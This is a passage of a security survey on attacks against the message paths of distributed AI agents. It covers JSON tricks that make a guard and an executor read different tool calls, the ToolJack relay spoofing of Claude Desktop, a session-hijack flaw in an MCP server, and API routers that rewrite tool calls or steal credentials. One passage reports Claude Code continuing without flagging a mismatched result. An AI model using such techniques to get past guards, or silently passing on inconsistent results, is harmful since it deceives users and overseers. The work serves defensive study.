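# Attacks on the data paths between the perception and action components of distributed AI agents

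## How a distributed agent passes data from perception to action

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly collecting observations, choosing an action and carrying it out. The component that chooses the action is now usually a large language model, a system trained on text that can write structured requests to other software. In a distributed agent, the components are separate programs that exchange messages, often between machines with different owners. Someone who can alter those messages can change what the agent does without modifying the model, its instructions or the programs that send and receive the messages.

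A *perception component* collects observations; it may be a browser extension, a sensor driver or a tool server (a program that answers an agent's requests for data or actions). An *action generator*, usually a language model or a controller, uses observations and instructions to choose an action. An *executor* carries out that action. A *channel* is any path between these components, and the components at its ends are its *endpoints*. An *on-path attacker* can read and change messages on a channel without controlling its endpoints.

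### The loop and its separate machines

*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop from perception to action for agents that operate ordinary software through its screen. The agent captures a screenshot or the underlying structure of a page and combines it with the task instructions and its memory. The model reasons about the next step and emits a command such as a click. Even when a single agent runs on a single desktop, a separate program, the orchestrator, executes the command. The agent then observes the effect and starts again.

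The components of a distributed agent are far apart because different parties own them. The most capable models run in their providers' data centres, while the invoice, browser or robot is with the customer, and the tools often belong to a third party. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how common protocols made such arrangements easy. Anthropic proposed the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a standard way for agents to call outside tools and data, and Google proposed the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A) in April 2025 for messages between agents. The survey gives the example of a user's agent that books a trip by talking to the agents of hotel and train companies.

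A request from the model to a tool, known as a *tool call*, passes through several components. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) lists the provider's interface, gateways that translate between providers' formats, the client's software library, the agent framework, a guard that approves or refuses the call, and finally the executor. Each may interpret the call afresh, and several write it out again before passing it on.

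A payment agent is a simple example of the loop. A program on a company's server extracts the amount and account number from each invoice file and sends them to a language model on a provider's servers. The model checks them against its instructions and orders a transfer, and a payment client at the company sends the order to the bank.

### The payment agent in symbols

Let *o* be the observation that the reader produces and *o′* the observation that the channel delivers. The action generator chooses

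*a* = policy(*h*, *o′*)

where *h* is the history: the instructions and everything the agent has received and done so far. The executor receives *a′*, which may differ from *a*. The agent adds *o′* and *a* to *h*, and the loop begins again. *PIPES* (2026), a work on defending agent perception, models the loop in much the same way, with each returned observation joining the history before the next choice. *Evo-Attacker* (2026) also uses a prime for the altered version of a tool's output.

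Suppose the invoice asks for 4,180 euros to be paid to account A, and an attacker on the first channel changes A to B. The model receives a request to pay 4,180 euros to account B and orders that payment. The money goes to the wrong account even though the model's policy is faultless, in the sense that it always chooses the action that would be right if the reader had really produced the observation the model received.

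A more capable model would still have this problem. In one case, the supplier's invoice names account B and nobody interferes. In another case with the same history, the invoice names account A and the attacker changes it to B. Both *h* and *o′* are identical in the two cases, so any function of them gives the same answer. Paying B is wrong in the second case, but an agent that refuses to pay also rejects the honest invoice in the first. To tell the cases apart, the agent needs further evidence, such as a record of the supplier's account that reached it by another route, or a mark on the message that only the reader could have made.

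Changing the data on the second channel can cause a wrong action even when *o′* equals *o*. Suppose the model correctly orders a payment to account A, but the payment client receives an order for account B. The client pays B, and the policy cannot affect the payment because it has already run.

A guard in front of the executor helps only if both extract the same order from a message. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested this on an airline task in which a customer asks an agent to cancel a reservation. A compromised gateway rewrote the tool call so that the guard's software read the customer's reservation and the executor's software read a stranger's. This worked because JSON, the text format of most tool calls, lets programs interpret some inputs differently. The guard approved the call, the executor cancelled the stranger's reservation, and the audit log recorded an approved cancellation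 of the customer's. For the payment agent, *a′* must therefore mean the order the client runs, rather than the string it receives.

Since *o′* enters the history, one false message can affect decisions after the step in which it arrived. If the agent stores B as the supplier's account, next month's genuine invoice naming account A will look anomalous. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, describe the general case, in which an adversarial input alters a decision, the decision changes memory or some outside state, and the agent later observes that state and bases another decision on it. *Artificial Id* (2026), which deals with agents that adapt to the consequences of their actions, concludes that recovery may require finding the stored state as well as blocking the bad action.

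### What an attacker can do to a message

An on-path attacker can perform six basic operations, each of which works on either the message to the model or the order to the payment client.

| Operation | On the way to the model | On the way to the payment client |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modify | Account A becomes account B, and the model orders a transfer to B | The model orders a payment to A, and the client receives B |
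| Forge | The model receives an invoice that the reader never read | The client receives an order that the model never gave |
| Drop | A credit note never arrives, and the agent pays the full sum | The order disappears, and the supplier goes unpaid |
| Delay | News that the supplier withdrew the invoice arrives after the payment | The order arrives after the due date |
| Reorder | A corrected invoice arrives before the original, and the agent pays the original amount | A cancellation arrives before its order, and the order then runs |
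| Replay | Last month's invoice arrives again as a new one | The client executes one genuine order twice |

An attacker need not make large changes, and a careful one passes on mostly genuine data. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) sets up an attack on an agent that tracks electricity demand, shifting ten of its readings by 600 megawatts each. Each shift is about one and a half times the agent's ordinary forecasting error, a size chosen to exceed normal noise without triggering a simple alarm. In *Evo-Attacker*, the adversary watches one agent's tool traffic and can change only a limited number of results, so it has to choose when a change will matter most.

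Attackers can also target the return path, because the payment client's report of success is itself an observation. If an attacker drops that report, the model may conclude that the transfer failed and order it again, causing a double payment even though the attacker has falsified no data. An attacker who has redirected the money to account B can also change the receipt so that the agent's history still shows account A. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) treats changes to tool inputs and changes to tool outputs as separate attack types, and counts both together in 81.9% of the attacks in its main dataset. This figure describes that dataset and is weak evidence of how often attackers make such changes in practice.

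Security engineers classify protections by the attacks they rule out. *Integrity* means that a message arrives as its sender produced it, which rules out undetected modification. *Authenticity* means that it comes from the sender it names, which rules out forgery. *Freshness* means that it belongs to the present exchange, which rules out replay. Adding an expiry time lets the receiver reject messages that were delayed too long, and adding a sequence number lets it detect reordering. No property of a message can protect against dropping, because the message never arrives. The receiver can at best notice a gap in the sequence numbers or a missing reply, and then decline to act.

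An unaltered, authentic message may still be old. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) addresses this with a single-use token that has a short expiry and a nonce (a value that never repeats). A message may also be false even if it is unaltered, authentic and recent. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes agents that fail to verify the authenticity, integrity and "epistemic reliability" of what they take in. For the payment agent, epistemic reliability means that the account on the invoice really is the supplier's, which the definitions above don't cover.

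### Four attackers behind one wrong payment

The same 4,180 euros can reach account B by way of four different attackers, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

Someone may write a deceptive invoice. If it contains text addressed to the model, such as an instruction to use a new account, this is *indirect prompt injection*, the planting of instructions in content that an agent later reads. Every message still arrives intact, so *o′* equals *o* and *a′* equals *a*. *ToolHazard* (2026) models the attack as a change to the environment that leaves the user's request, the system's instructions, the tools and the model unchanged. The attack succeeds when the planted instruction controls the agent's decision.

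An attacker may instead fool the reader or the model with *adversarial input*, which is material designed to make a machine misread it. A printed pattern might cause the reader to extract account B where a person sees account A, and the channel would then transmit the wrong account unaltered. Jones and colleagues discuss a related attack on screen-operating agents, in which overlays and false buttons cause the agent to misidentify what it is clicking.

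A third attacker controls an endpoint, either the reader or the payment client, and can make it send false data. *MalTool* (2026) studies such malicious tools, including ones that insert false records into an agent's memory or knowledge base. Signatures do not protect against this attacker, because a malicious reader can sign its own false output.

The on-path attacker does not change the invoice, the reader, the model or the payment client, and does not need to plant an instruction. Account B is an ordinary value for the account number field, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands will not detect it.

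Several of these attacks can give the model the same input. *Triggers and Diagnostics* describes this for electricity readings, where a compromised sensor, a spoofed meter and an interceptor on the link can all supply the same false number. To trace the wrong payment, an investigator would have to compare records from different points on the path. If the invoice itself names account B, its writer is the likely suspect. If the invoice names A but the reader's record shows B, the fault lies in the reader or in what it was shown. If the reader's record shows A but the model's shows B, that points to the first channel. If the model ordered a payment to A but the bank paid B, the second channel and the payment client are suspect. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the attacker could not edit the records.

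The attacker's position also changes what an attack can achieve. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz report separate results for attackers who write content, control a tool server or sit on the path. An on-path attacker got their test agent to create a file with a name that the guard blocks. The same trick failed in all 100 calls when it was placed in content that the model read, because the models did not reproduce it in the form the attack needed. The content attacker did better when one of the values in a tool call was itself a block of JSON text. The models then copied disguised material word for word, and when the researchers replayed the calls, guard and executor disagreed on 82 of 84 for one kind of disguise and on 72 of 84 for another. A model in the path is thus a partial obstacle to a content attacker, but not to an on-path attacker, who writes after the model has finished.

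Some defences against prompt injection assume there is no on-path attacker. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) limits what an agent may do after reading hostile content, but it assumes that retrieved content reaches the agent without tampering and leaves network interception out of scope. This is a legitimate scope, but good results for such a defence are not evidence of how it handles altered messages.

Research has also focused more on perception than on action. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and placed about 66% of them on the perception layer, which covers prompt injection, adversarial inputs and attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. Attacks on the action layer accounted for 4.7%. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that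 the most dangerous threats often arise where components meet, but gives no measurements to support this judgement. Its example is a faulty retrieval that misleads a planner, which need not involve an on-path attacker.

### Where encryption in transit ends

The usual protection for a network connection is Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure web addresses. It encrypts what passes between two programs, detects alterations, and lets a client check the server's identity. Suppose the payment agent's reader has a direct TLS connection to the model's provider. An outsider on the office network cannot read the account number, and trying to change it breaks the connection. TLS also numbers what it sends, so the outsider cannot replay recorded traffic within the same connection. The outsider can still block or slow the traffic.

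Now put an *intermediary* between them, a service that receives messages in readable form and passes them on. The reader opens one TLS connection to the intermediary, and the intermediary opens another to the provider:

reader —(TLS)→ intermediary —(TLS)→ model

The first connection delivers account A intact to the intermediary, which decrypts the message because it has to read it to choose a provider or translate the format. If the intermediary replaces A with B, it encrypts the altered message for the second connection, which delivers account B intact. Every check passes, and the provider can't tell from its protected connection to the intermediary what the reader wrote.

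Protection of this kind is *hop-by-hop*, meaning that it ends and begins again at each intermediary. *End-to-end* protection lets the final recipient verify a message regardless of what lies between, for example by checking a signature that the reader attaches and the intermediary cannot produce. An intermediary can also replay a message, because it holds the message in readable form and can send it again later over a new, valid connection. In this sense, *The AAM/5C Model* is right to warn that channel encryption "does not prevent replay".

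Model API routers, services that pass requests on to one of several model providers, are intermediaries of this type, and some already rewrite tool calls openly, according to Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz. A router between the company and its provider would carry the invoice data to the model and the payment order back, so it could alter either one. Relays between a desktop program and a browser raise the same problem. In Preamble's *ToolJack* (2026), a researcher tested an AI assistant by supplying it with false web pages, which reached it over the same authenticated channel as genuine results.

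### Names for the attack, and OWASP's category

"Trusted channel exploitation" describes these attacks fairly, but it is not a settled term, and a search for it will miss most of the relevant work. Researchers who study cooperating language-model agents write of *communication attacks*, and those who study API routers write of a *malicious intermediary*. *Message tampering* is the older, more general security term, and *man-in-the-middle* describes the position from which an attacker tampers with messages. Preamble introduced *tool relay spoofing* for attacks that intercept and replace tool responses in real time. These terms overlap, and some also cover an attacker who controls an endpoint, so a reader comparing two results has to check where each attacker was positioned.

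Practitioners are likely to meet the subject through the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, published on 9 December 2025, includes Insecure Inter-Agent Communication as the seventh entry, ASI07 (OWASP, 2025). *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by the list's co-lead, defines this as a lack of encryption, authentication or checks on meaning that lets an attacker tamper with messages between agents, replay them or manipulate the agents' goals. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker registers a false agent under a copied description, and other agents then send it their coordination messages. Microsoft defines the problem similarly and gives weak authentication and integrity checks as the cause.

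ASI07's place on the list shows that practitioners take the risk seriously, but it is weak evidence of how often the risk occurs. The list's announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), names an incident or exploit for six of the ten entries. For ASI07, it states only that spoofed messages "misdirected entire clusters", without naming a case. Academic evidence is also limited. Baek and colleagues examined 22 attack studies with public code or data and found that most of the evidence came from single-agent systems.

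Whether ASI07 covers the payment example depends on what kind of component the invoice reader is. If the reader is itself a language-model agent, its message to the model is communication between agents and falls under ASI07. If it is an ordinary program that extracts two fields, the same alteration happens between an agent and a tool. Preamble interprets ASI07 as covering only the first case, and adds that no widely adopted framework requires tools to authenticate the results they return. OWASP's fourth entry, on supply chains, does address some false tool output, since it includes impersonated tools. However, that entry concerns which tools an agent loads and trusts, and a company could vet its invoice reader thoroughly and still pay account B if an attacker altered the reader's message in transit.

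## A browser relay that fed an assistant false pages

The payment agent is hypothetical, but Jeremy McHugh of the security vendor Preamble has tested a similar attack on a commercial product, Claude Desktop, which runs Anthropic's Claude assistant on a personal computer. He published the test, called ToolJack, in March 2026. Claude Desktop can use Chrome through an extension called Claude in Chrome. McHugh replaced the extension with his own program, and Claude then summarised web pages that did not exist.

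### How the relay connected assistant and browser

The extension is both a perception component and an action component. It reads pages for Claude and also clicks, types and moves between sites, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*. In the setup McHugh tested, Claude Desktop and the extension each opened an encrypted connection to a relay in Anthropic's cloud, even when both ran on the same computer. The relay passed tool calls to the extension and sent tool results back. Claude Desktop depended on the relay to find the right browser.

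To join the relay, a program had to present a token, a string of characters that proves a login. The token identified the user's account, not the machine, so a token issued on one computer also worked for the extensions on every other computer signed in to that account. Bay Security's *Claude's Browser Extension* (2026), another vendor's study of the same relay, describes this as a single room per account that every browser running the extension enters. A tool call could specify its target device, but the identifier was a random value that the browser stored and the relay never verified. If a call didn't specify a device, every connected extension carried it out.

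When several programs were in one room, the relay had to select which one would answer for the browser. Preamble reports that the relay based this on the programs' behaviour instead of cryptographic proof of identity. A new program could therefore gain priority over the real extension and receive the assistant's tool calls.

The tool results also lacked message authentication, so Claude Desktop could not verify who had sent them or distinguish a correctly formatted forgery from a real result.

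ToolJack needed all three weaknesses. If Anthropic had bound each token to one device's hardware, a token copied to another machine would have been useless there. If the relay had sent calls only to a browser whose identity it had verified, McHugh's program could have joined the room but would have received nothing. If results had been authenticated, the program could still have taken a request and left it unanswered, but it could not have passed Claude a false answer.

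### Four real tabs and two invented ones

McHugh had four tabs open in his browser and asked Claude about them. Claude made a tool call for a list of tabs, and the relay delivered the call to McHugh's program, which replied with two tabs he had invented. In Preamble's published example, one is a question on the programming help site Stack Overflow about software that fails to build, and the other is a documentation page about a related error.

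Claude next requested the text of the two pages. McHugh's program supplied it, including the votes and user pictures of a Stack Overflow thread, and named the real websites as the source. Claude summarised this text for the user. It reported only the two invented tabs and could no longer see the four real ones.

In the notation used for the payment agent, *o* was a list of four tabs and *o′* a list of two. The attack combined two of the six operations, forging a result and dropping the call that should have produced the real one. McHugh's program posed as the endpoint of the channel, without altering any message in transit. The distinction hardly matters for Claude Desktop, which receives whatever the attacker chooses in either case.

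Anyone who compared Claude's summary with the browser window would notice that the pages did not match, so Preamble's statement that the victim sees no sign of the attack is a little too strong for this demonstration. McHugh could also open blank tabs on the victim's machine without triggering a consent request, and Claude would receive invented contents for them, but the victim could still notice the empty tabs. A more cautious attacker would leave all four tabs in place and change one figure on one page. The same weaknesses seem to allow this, though Preamble does not report trying it.

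The four-to-two replacement is also a single demonstration. Preamble does not report how often the program won priority at the relay, so the test shows that the attack can work but not how reliably.

### False summaries and refused commands

McHugh wanted to know whether controlling what Claude saw in the browser would let him control its actions. Claude Desktop can run commands on the user's computer, and he added text to the false pages to try to make it do so. This made the attack a form of indirect prompt injection, except that he did not have to wait for the user to visit a page he had prepared. In dozens of attempts, Claude never ran a command he had planted.

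He refined the planted text through 14 variants. Preamble describes three stages of that work in detail. The instructions were first in plain view, then invisible to a human reader, and finally reworded as routine website housekeeping. Claude refused them at all three stages and also warned the user at the first. It reacted to direct orders addressed to AI systems, writing that did not suit the supposed website, and strings that looked like passwords or keys, and it sometimes checked a claim by searching the web. The instructions at these stages asked Claude to collect information about the tabs and send it elsewhere, so readers can examine less of the evidence about running commands than the headline result suggests.

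Fourteen failures are a small sample in any case. If each variant had the same chance *p* of success and the outcomes were independent, the probability that all 14 would fail is

(1 − *p*)¹⁴

This probability is still 5% when *p* is about 0.19, so the result is compatible with a success rate of almost one in five. The calculation is rough, because McHugh wrote each variant with earlier failures in mind and tried some more than once. He warns that the refusals do not prove every such text would fail.

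Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from August 2026, reports later and larger tests by professional testers. Without further safeguards, attacks whose planted text reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% of the time against the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic then added probes, which scan tool results for planted instructions, and a classifier that compares each intended action with the user's request. With both in place, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the results agree with McHugh's finding that the model is a real obstacle to planted commands.

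They provide little information about false facts. An invented sales figure, like the false account number in the payment example, contains no instruction for a probe to find, and the user asked for a summary of the page, so the classifier has nothing to flag. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, about the company's product for longer tasks, describes a task much like the payment agent's. Claude opens several suppliers' websites, reads the invoices and enters the amounts and dates in a spreadsheet. An attacker who could forge the page contents could change an amount, and all of Claude's later actions would still match the request.

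An assistant that refuses a planted instruction can still pass on false information from the same page. At the first of the three stages, Claude ignored the instruction planted in the page and summarised what Preamble calls its legitimate content. If an attacker has forged the whole page, none of that content is legitimate, and the summary repeats the remaining falsehoods. Claude's web searches were the only defence McHugh observed that tests whether a claim is true, and they cannot verify a company's internal sales figures or an unpaid invoice.

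The model's caution also protects only one direction of the channel. The model reads a false page when it arrives and may object, but it takes no part when an attacker with a valid token sends a command straight to the extension, as McHugh did to open the blank tabs, so it cannot refuse. His results reflect well on the model but are not evidence that the channel is safe, because the channel had already delivered the forged content every time Claude had a chance to refuse it.

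### Whether the attack matters if the attacker is already inside

ToolJack's first step is demanding because the attacker must already have a program running on the victim's computer under the victim's user account. That program takes login data that can be used to obtain a relay token. Anthropic classified the report as "Informative", meaning that it accepted the findings as useful information but not as a vulnerability within its threat model, the set of attackers the product is meant to resist. It reasoned that such a program can already do as much or more by ordinary means, such as recording keystrokes, taking screenshots, reading files and interfering with other programs. Claude Desktop does not try to defend itself against other programs run by the same user, and few desktop applications do.

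McHugh accepts these points and calls the position reasonable. It is hard to dispute for an attack confined to one computer, because a program that can alter Claude Desktop's memory could change the assistant's answer before it reaches the screen, without using the relay. Signed tool results might not stop such a program, since one running as the user could try to steal the signing key or make the extension sign false data.

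*How we hijacked a browser through Claude's Chrome extension* (Hand, 2026), from the same month, supports the same conclusion. It examines a local connection that let programs on a Windows computer send tool calls to the extension without checking which program was calling. The extension asked the user before it acted on a new website, but it stored the approvals in an unsigned file, and Hand added one of his own. He could then run code inside a page where the user was logged in, without any prompt appearing, which gave him far more power than supplying two false tabs. Anthropic closed that report too, because the attack required code running on the machine. Hand's result supports this reasoning less than it first appears to, because the attacker's extra power came from Anthropic's own extension and not from ordinary means.

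The reasoning has a clearer gap when a user has two computers. Suppose an employee uses one Claude account on a company laptop and on an old home computer, and the home computer has malware. The malware can read everything on the home computer but ordinarily has no access to the laptop. With a token valid for the whole account, it can reach the laptop's browser through the relay.

Bay Security discovered this property by accident, when a browser command meant for one laptop ran on an engineer's machine in the next room. Its researchers then connected two browsers to one account and requested the list of tabs from the first machine. The tab numbers and window size showed that the second machine had answered, though no one had attacked the system, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, continued without reporting the mismatch. Anthropic told Bay that commands were meant to work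 across devices and that it had chosen not to enforce the device identifier. That convenience is defensible, but it is hard to reconcile with an argument that the damage from a compromised computer stops at that computer.

In his reply to Anthropic, McHugh says he expects remote agents to make local access an ordinary part of the design instead of a barrier, so that an attacker may need only a stolen cloud credential. Anthropic's products have moved in that direction. Since August 2026, sessions in the browser's side panel have been tied to the user's account instead of to one device, and a user can start a task in the browser and continue it on a phone.

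That is a reason to protect the credentials better, but it does not show that they have become easier to steal. An agent on a provider's servers need not share a computer with the user's downloads, which removes the foothold that ToolJack used. Some local components also remain, since Claude Desktop must still be open when Claude controls Chrome from another application, according to Anthropic's help page. McHugh concedes that most organisations may never face this attack. His prediction is plausible for services that accept a copied token from any machine, but much less plausible for those that tie the token to a device.

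### Independent checks and later changes

ToolJack is one vendor's test of one product on three devices the researcher owned, and Preamble has not released the program he used. Bay Security independently confirmed that the relay served a whole account and that a result from the wrong machine could pass as the right one. Neither Bay nor Hand repeated the test with false pages. Both work for companies that sell monitoring of AI agents, which gives them an interest in alarming results, although Anthropic acknowledged the behaviour that Bay describes.

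The two accounts disagree about whether the local connection carried tool calls. Bay found only status messages on the local connection on its machines, and concluded that every tool call went through the cloud. Hand sent tool calls over a local connection and they worked. Perhaps the software normally used the cloud but left the local connection open to any program that tried it, or perhaps the versions differed. In either case, a company that watched only the traffic to the relay could have missed commands sent over the local connection.

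Anthropic has since let users choose which connected browser Claude Code uses, a change announced in its release notes for the last week of May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code asks users to choose when several browsers are connected and keeps to that choice when another one connects. The extension must also belong to the same organisation as Claude Code, even if both use the same account. An employee who keeps work and private use in separate organisations would therefore avoid the kind of mix-up that Bay experienced.

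A lasting choice of browser is directly relevant to how McHugh's program displaced the extension. How much it would hinder a deliberate attacker depends on whether the relay can verify that a program claiming to be the chosen browser is that browser. The documentation does not explain whether it can. It covers Claude Code but not Claude Desktop, and does not mention authenticated tool results. Anthropic does not connect the change with ToolJack.

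### A guessable session number in an MCP server

A 2025 flaw in oatpp-mcp shows that an attacker can send false tool results to an assistant without running anything on the user's computer. The software adds the Model Context Protocol to Oat++, a C++ framework for building web services. The security company JFrog found the flaw, which is catalogued as CVE-2025-6515. JFrog's advisory, *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025), rates its severity as medium (6.8 out of 10) and states that an attacker with network access to the server could take over a legitimate client's session and have malicious responses returned to that client.

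The weakness was in how the server told its clients apart, which JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) describes. A client opens a connection, keeps it open, and receives a session identifier from the server. The client sends each later request separately, marked with that identifier, and the server answers over the open connection. Anyone else who knows the identifier can therefore send a request whose answer goes to that client.

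Oatpp-mcp used the memory address of each session's record as the session identifier. Programs reuse memory, so a new session may get the same address as an old one. An attacker who had collected identifiers from old sessions could therefore have a new client's identifier without intercepting any of that client's traffic.

JFrog tried this with a Claude client and a test server that recommended software packages. The user asked for an image-processing package, and the attacker sent his own requests under the user's session identifier. Claude presented the package the attacker had chosen and discarded the answer to the user's question. A programmer who followed that advice could have installed malicious software.

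The attack worked only if the server used the older of MCP's two web transports and the attacker could reach it over the network. A server that communicated only with programs on its own machine was not exposed in this way. The attack also depended on the client. Most clients accept an answer only if it carries a number they expect, but many count upwards, so an attacker can guess the next number. JFrog ran the test on its own server and reports no attack on real users.

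The oatpp flaw supports McHugh's forecast better than Anthropic's product announcements do, because the attacker needed no local foothold. McHugh's program, ToolJack, forged its results, whereas in JFrog's test the false answer came from the real server, in reply to a request that the user's client had never made. A signature from the server would have been valid on that answer, so the client would also have needed proof that the answer was to its own request.

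The server-side fix is simple, and JFrog recommends random session identifiers with at least 128 bits of entropy, meaning at least 2¹²⁸ equally likely values. An attacker making a billion guesses a second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding a particular session. JFrog also advises servers to let old sessions expire, and clients to use unpredictable request numbers and reject any answer that doesn't match. According to JFrog, the specification of the newer web transport already calls for unique and cryptographically secure session identifiers, while the older one did not explicitly require uniqueness. The advisory gave no mitigation, and in June 2026 Positive Technologies' vulnerability database entry, *PT-2025-42788 · Oatpp-Mcp · Oatpp-Mcp*, still had no information about a fixed version.

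## Model API routers that rewrite tool calls

ToolJack and the oatpp-mcp flaw both gave an assistant false information. A model API router can do the same, but it also carries the model's responses back to the client, the program that executes the model's tool calls. The router can therefore change a tool call after the model has issued it, so the client may run a different command even when the model's original call was correct.

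### What a router does and why it reads everything

A router accepts requests at one address, forwards each to a model provider it chooses, and returns the answer. Developers use routers to reach many providers' models through a single account, and to spread the load or switch models when one fails. Routers can also be cheaper. OpenRouter, a large commercial router, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*). In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a commentary on a study of 428 routers, Crosley (2026) writes that they are especially common where providers restrict access, charge high prices or impose quotas.

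A developer adds a router by replacing the provider's address with the router's in the agent's settings. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (*Rewriting the Response Path*, 2026) looked at 25 popular agents and similar programs for which such a setting would make sense, and found that 23 let users enter their own credentials or address. The share of users who have added a router may be much smaller than the share of programs that allow one.

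The router decrypts the requests and responses it forwards. It may need only the model's name and the user's key, which it replaces with one that the provider accepts, but TLS encrypts the request as a whole, so the router must decrypt the rest too. For a coding agent, the rest includes the agent's instructions, parts of the source code and the results of earlier tool calls. The model's response contains the next tool call.

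A request may also pass through routers the developer has never heard of. In an example that Crosley takes from the study, a developer buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. That reseller uses keys from a larger reseller, which sends the traffic through OpenRouter to the company that runs the model. All three intermediaries can read and change the request before it reaches the model, and the developer chose only the first.

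### The response produced and the response consumed

Fu and colleagues divide a model's response into two parts:

*r* = ⟨text, action⟩

A model's response contains text, which is the explanation the developer reads, and an action, which is the tool call. Let *r* be the response the provider produces and *r′* the response the router delivers. The client executes the action in *r′*, which may differ from the one in *r*. On a direct connection *r* and *r′* are identical, so agent designers had little reason to distinguish them.

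Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add an image library to a project. The model replies with a sentence announcing the installation and a command that performs it. The router changes the package name in the command and leaves the sentence unchanged. The developer then reads what the model intended to do, while the computer installs a different package.

Luo and colleagues call this the "response-path integrity gap" and define it by a missing check. A client should execute a tool call *c* only if auth(*c*) = 1, meaning that the chosen model produced it. Clients skip this check and run any call in a valid format, because providers attach nothing that would let them verify a call's origin.

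The model's caution stopped McHugh's planted commands in the ToolJack test, but it cannot stop a router from rewriting tool calls. Luo and colleagues compared a rewriting router with prompt injection on ASB, a set of security tests for agents that use tools. Changing one field of the response misdirected the agent on 89.1% of the tasks, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection, and the agent still completed the user's task.

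### Testing 428 routers

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for routers that already do this. They bought 28 paid routers from Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

Crosley describes the test reported in the full paper. For each router, the researchers opened an account and connected a coding agent inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a program can do. The agent worked on tasks that require shell commands, package installations and file changes. The sandbox executed every tool call the router returned and monitored network connections, files and running programs. A separate analysis agent then classified the suspicious cases as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

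A router counted as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a tool call into an attacker's command or made the call install an attacker's package. To detect theft, the researchers sent canary credentials through the routers. These were keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, that nobody had a legitimate reason to use. A router counted as touching a key if someone used the key after it had passed through that router. The researchers also planted the key to an Ethereum wallet holding less than 50 dollars.

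| Finding | 28 paid routers | 400 free routers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Injected it only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Touched planted AWS credentials | 0 | 17 |
| Drained the test wallet | 0 | 1 |

These numbers don't show that paid routers are safer. One injecting router in 28 is 3.6%, against 2% of the free ones, but the 95% confidence interval for the paid share runs from about 0.1% to 18%. The absence of credential theft among paid routers is also weak evidence. If they stole at the same rate as the free ones, a sample of 28 would still contain no thief about 30% of the time:

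(1 − 17/400)²⁸ ≈ 0.30

One of the two conditional routers began interfering only after 50 requests. The other interfered only on Rust or Go projects, and only when the agent seemed to be running commands without asking its user. A developer who tested the first for 20 requests, or the second on a Python project, would have found nothing wrong. The researchers' own tests were also finite, so nine injecting routers is a minimum. The count of 17 is also a minimum, because a thief can keep a credential for later without leaving a trace the owner could observe.

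Because routers form chains, a service behind the router the researchers tested may be responsible for some of these findings. The harm to the user is the same either way, but the table counts unsafe paths and may overstate the number of dishonest operators.

Nine of the 428 routers is about 2%, but that rate can't be applied to routers in general. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free routers were built from two open-source templates. The study left out company-run and invitation-only services, and did not test OpenRouter or LiteLLM, an open-source router that organisations run themselves. The rate may be lower among established companies, which have contracts and reputations to protect, but nobody seems to have measured it. The study also counts each router once, regardless of its traffic. It does show that people were already offering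 routers that rewrite tool calls, some of them for money.

### Strangers' sessions on the researchers' own relays

Liu and colleagues also ran two "poisoning studies" of how a seemingly honest router can expose its users to someone else. In one, they leaked their own OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators use. Strangers then used the key to generate 100 million tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure usage) from GPT-5.4, including in more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. The researchers could not always tell from the provider's logs whether a router operator, an unrelated person or a service further along a chain had used the key. The study shows that routed traffic can become visible to the owner of a leaked key, but not that the owner could have altered it.

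In the other study, the researchers set up deliberately weak relays on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses and waited for others to find them. The relays received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses, many of them probably ordinary scanning. They were later absorbed into paths that served real agents, which put the researchers in a position to alter the traffic. The relays handled about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials in 440 Codex sessions, spread over 398 projects or machines. The agents' users had configured some other service and could not have known where their requests went.

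All 440 sessions could run shell commands that came back through the relay, and 401 (91%) ran tool calls without user approval. An attacker in the researchers' position could have run commands in those 401 sessions without a trigger or disguise. The researchers kept only aggregate metadata and salted hashes, one-way codes that stand in for the original data. The 91% is not a good estimate for developers in general, since people who buy access through a chain of cheap relays may be more willing to turn off permission prompts.

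### Replaying altered responses to four coding agents

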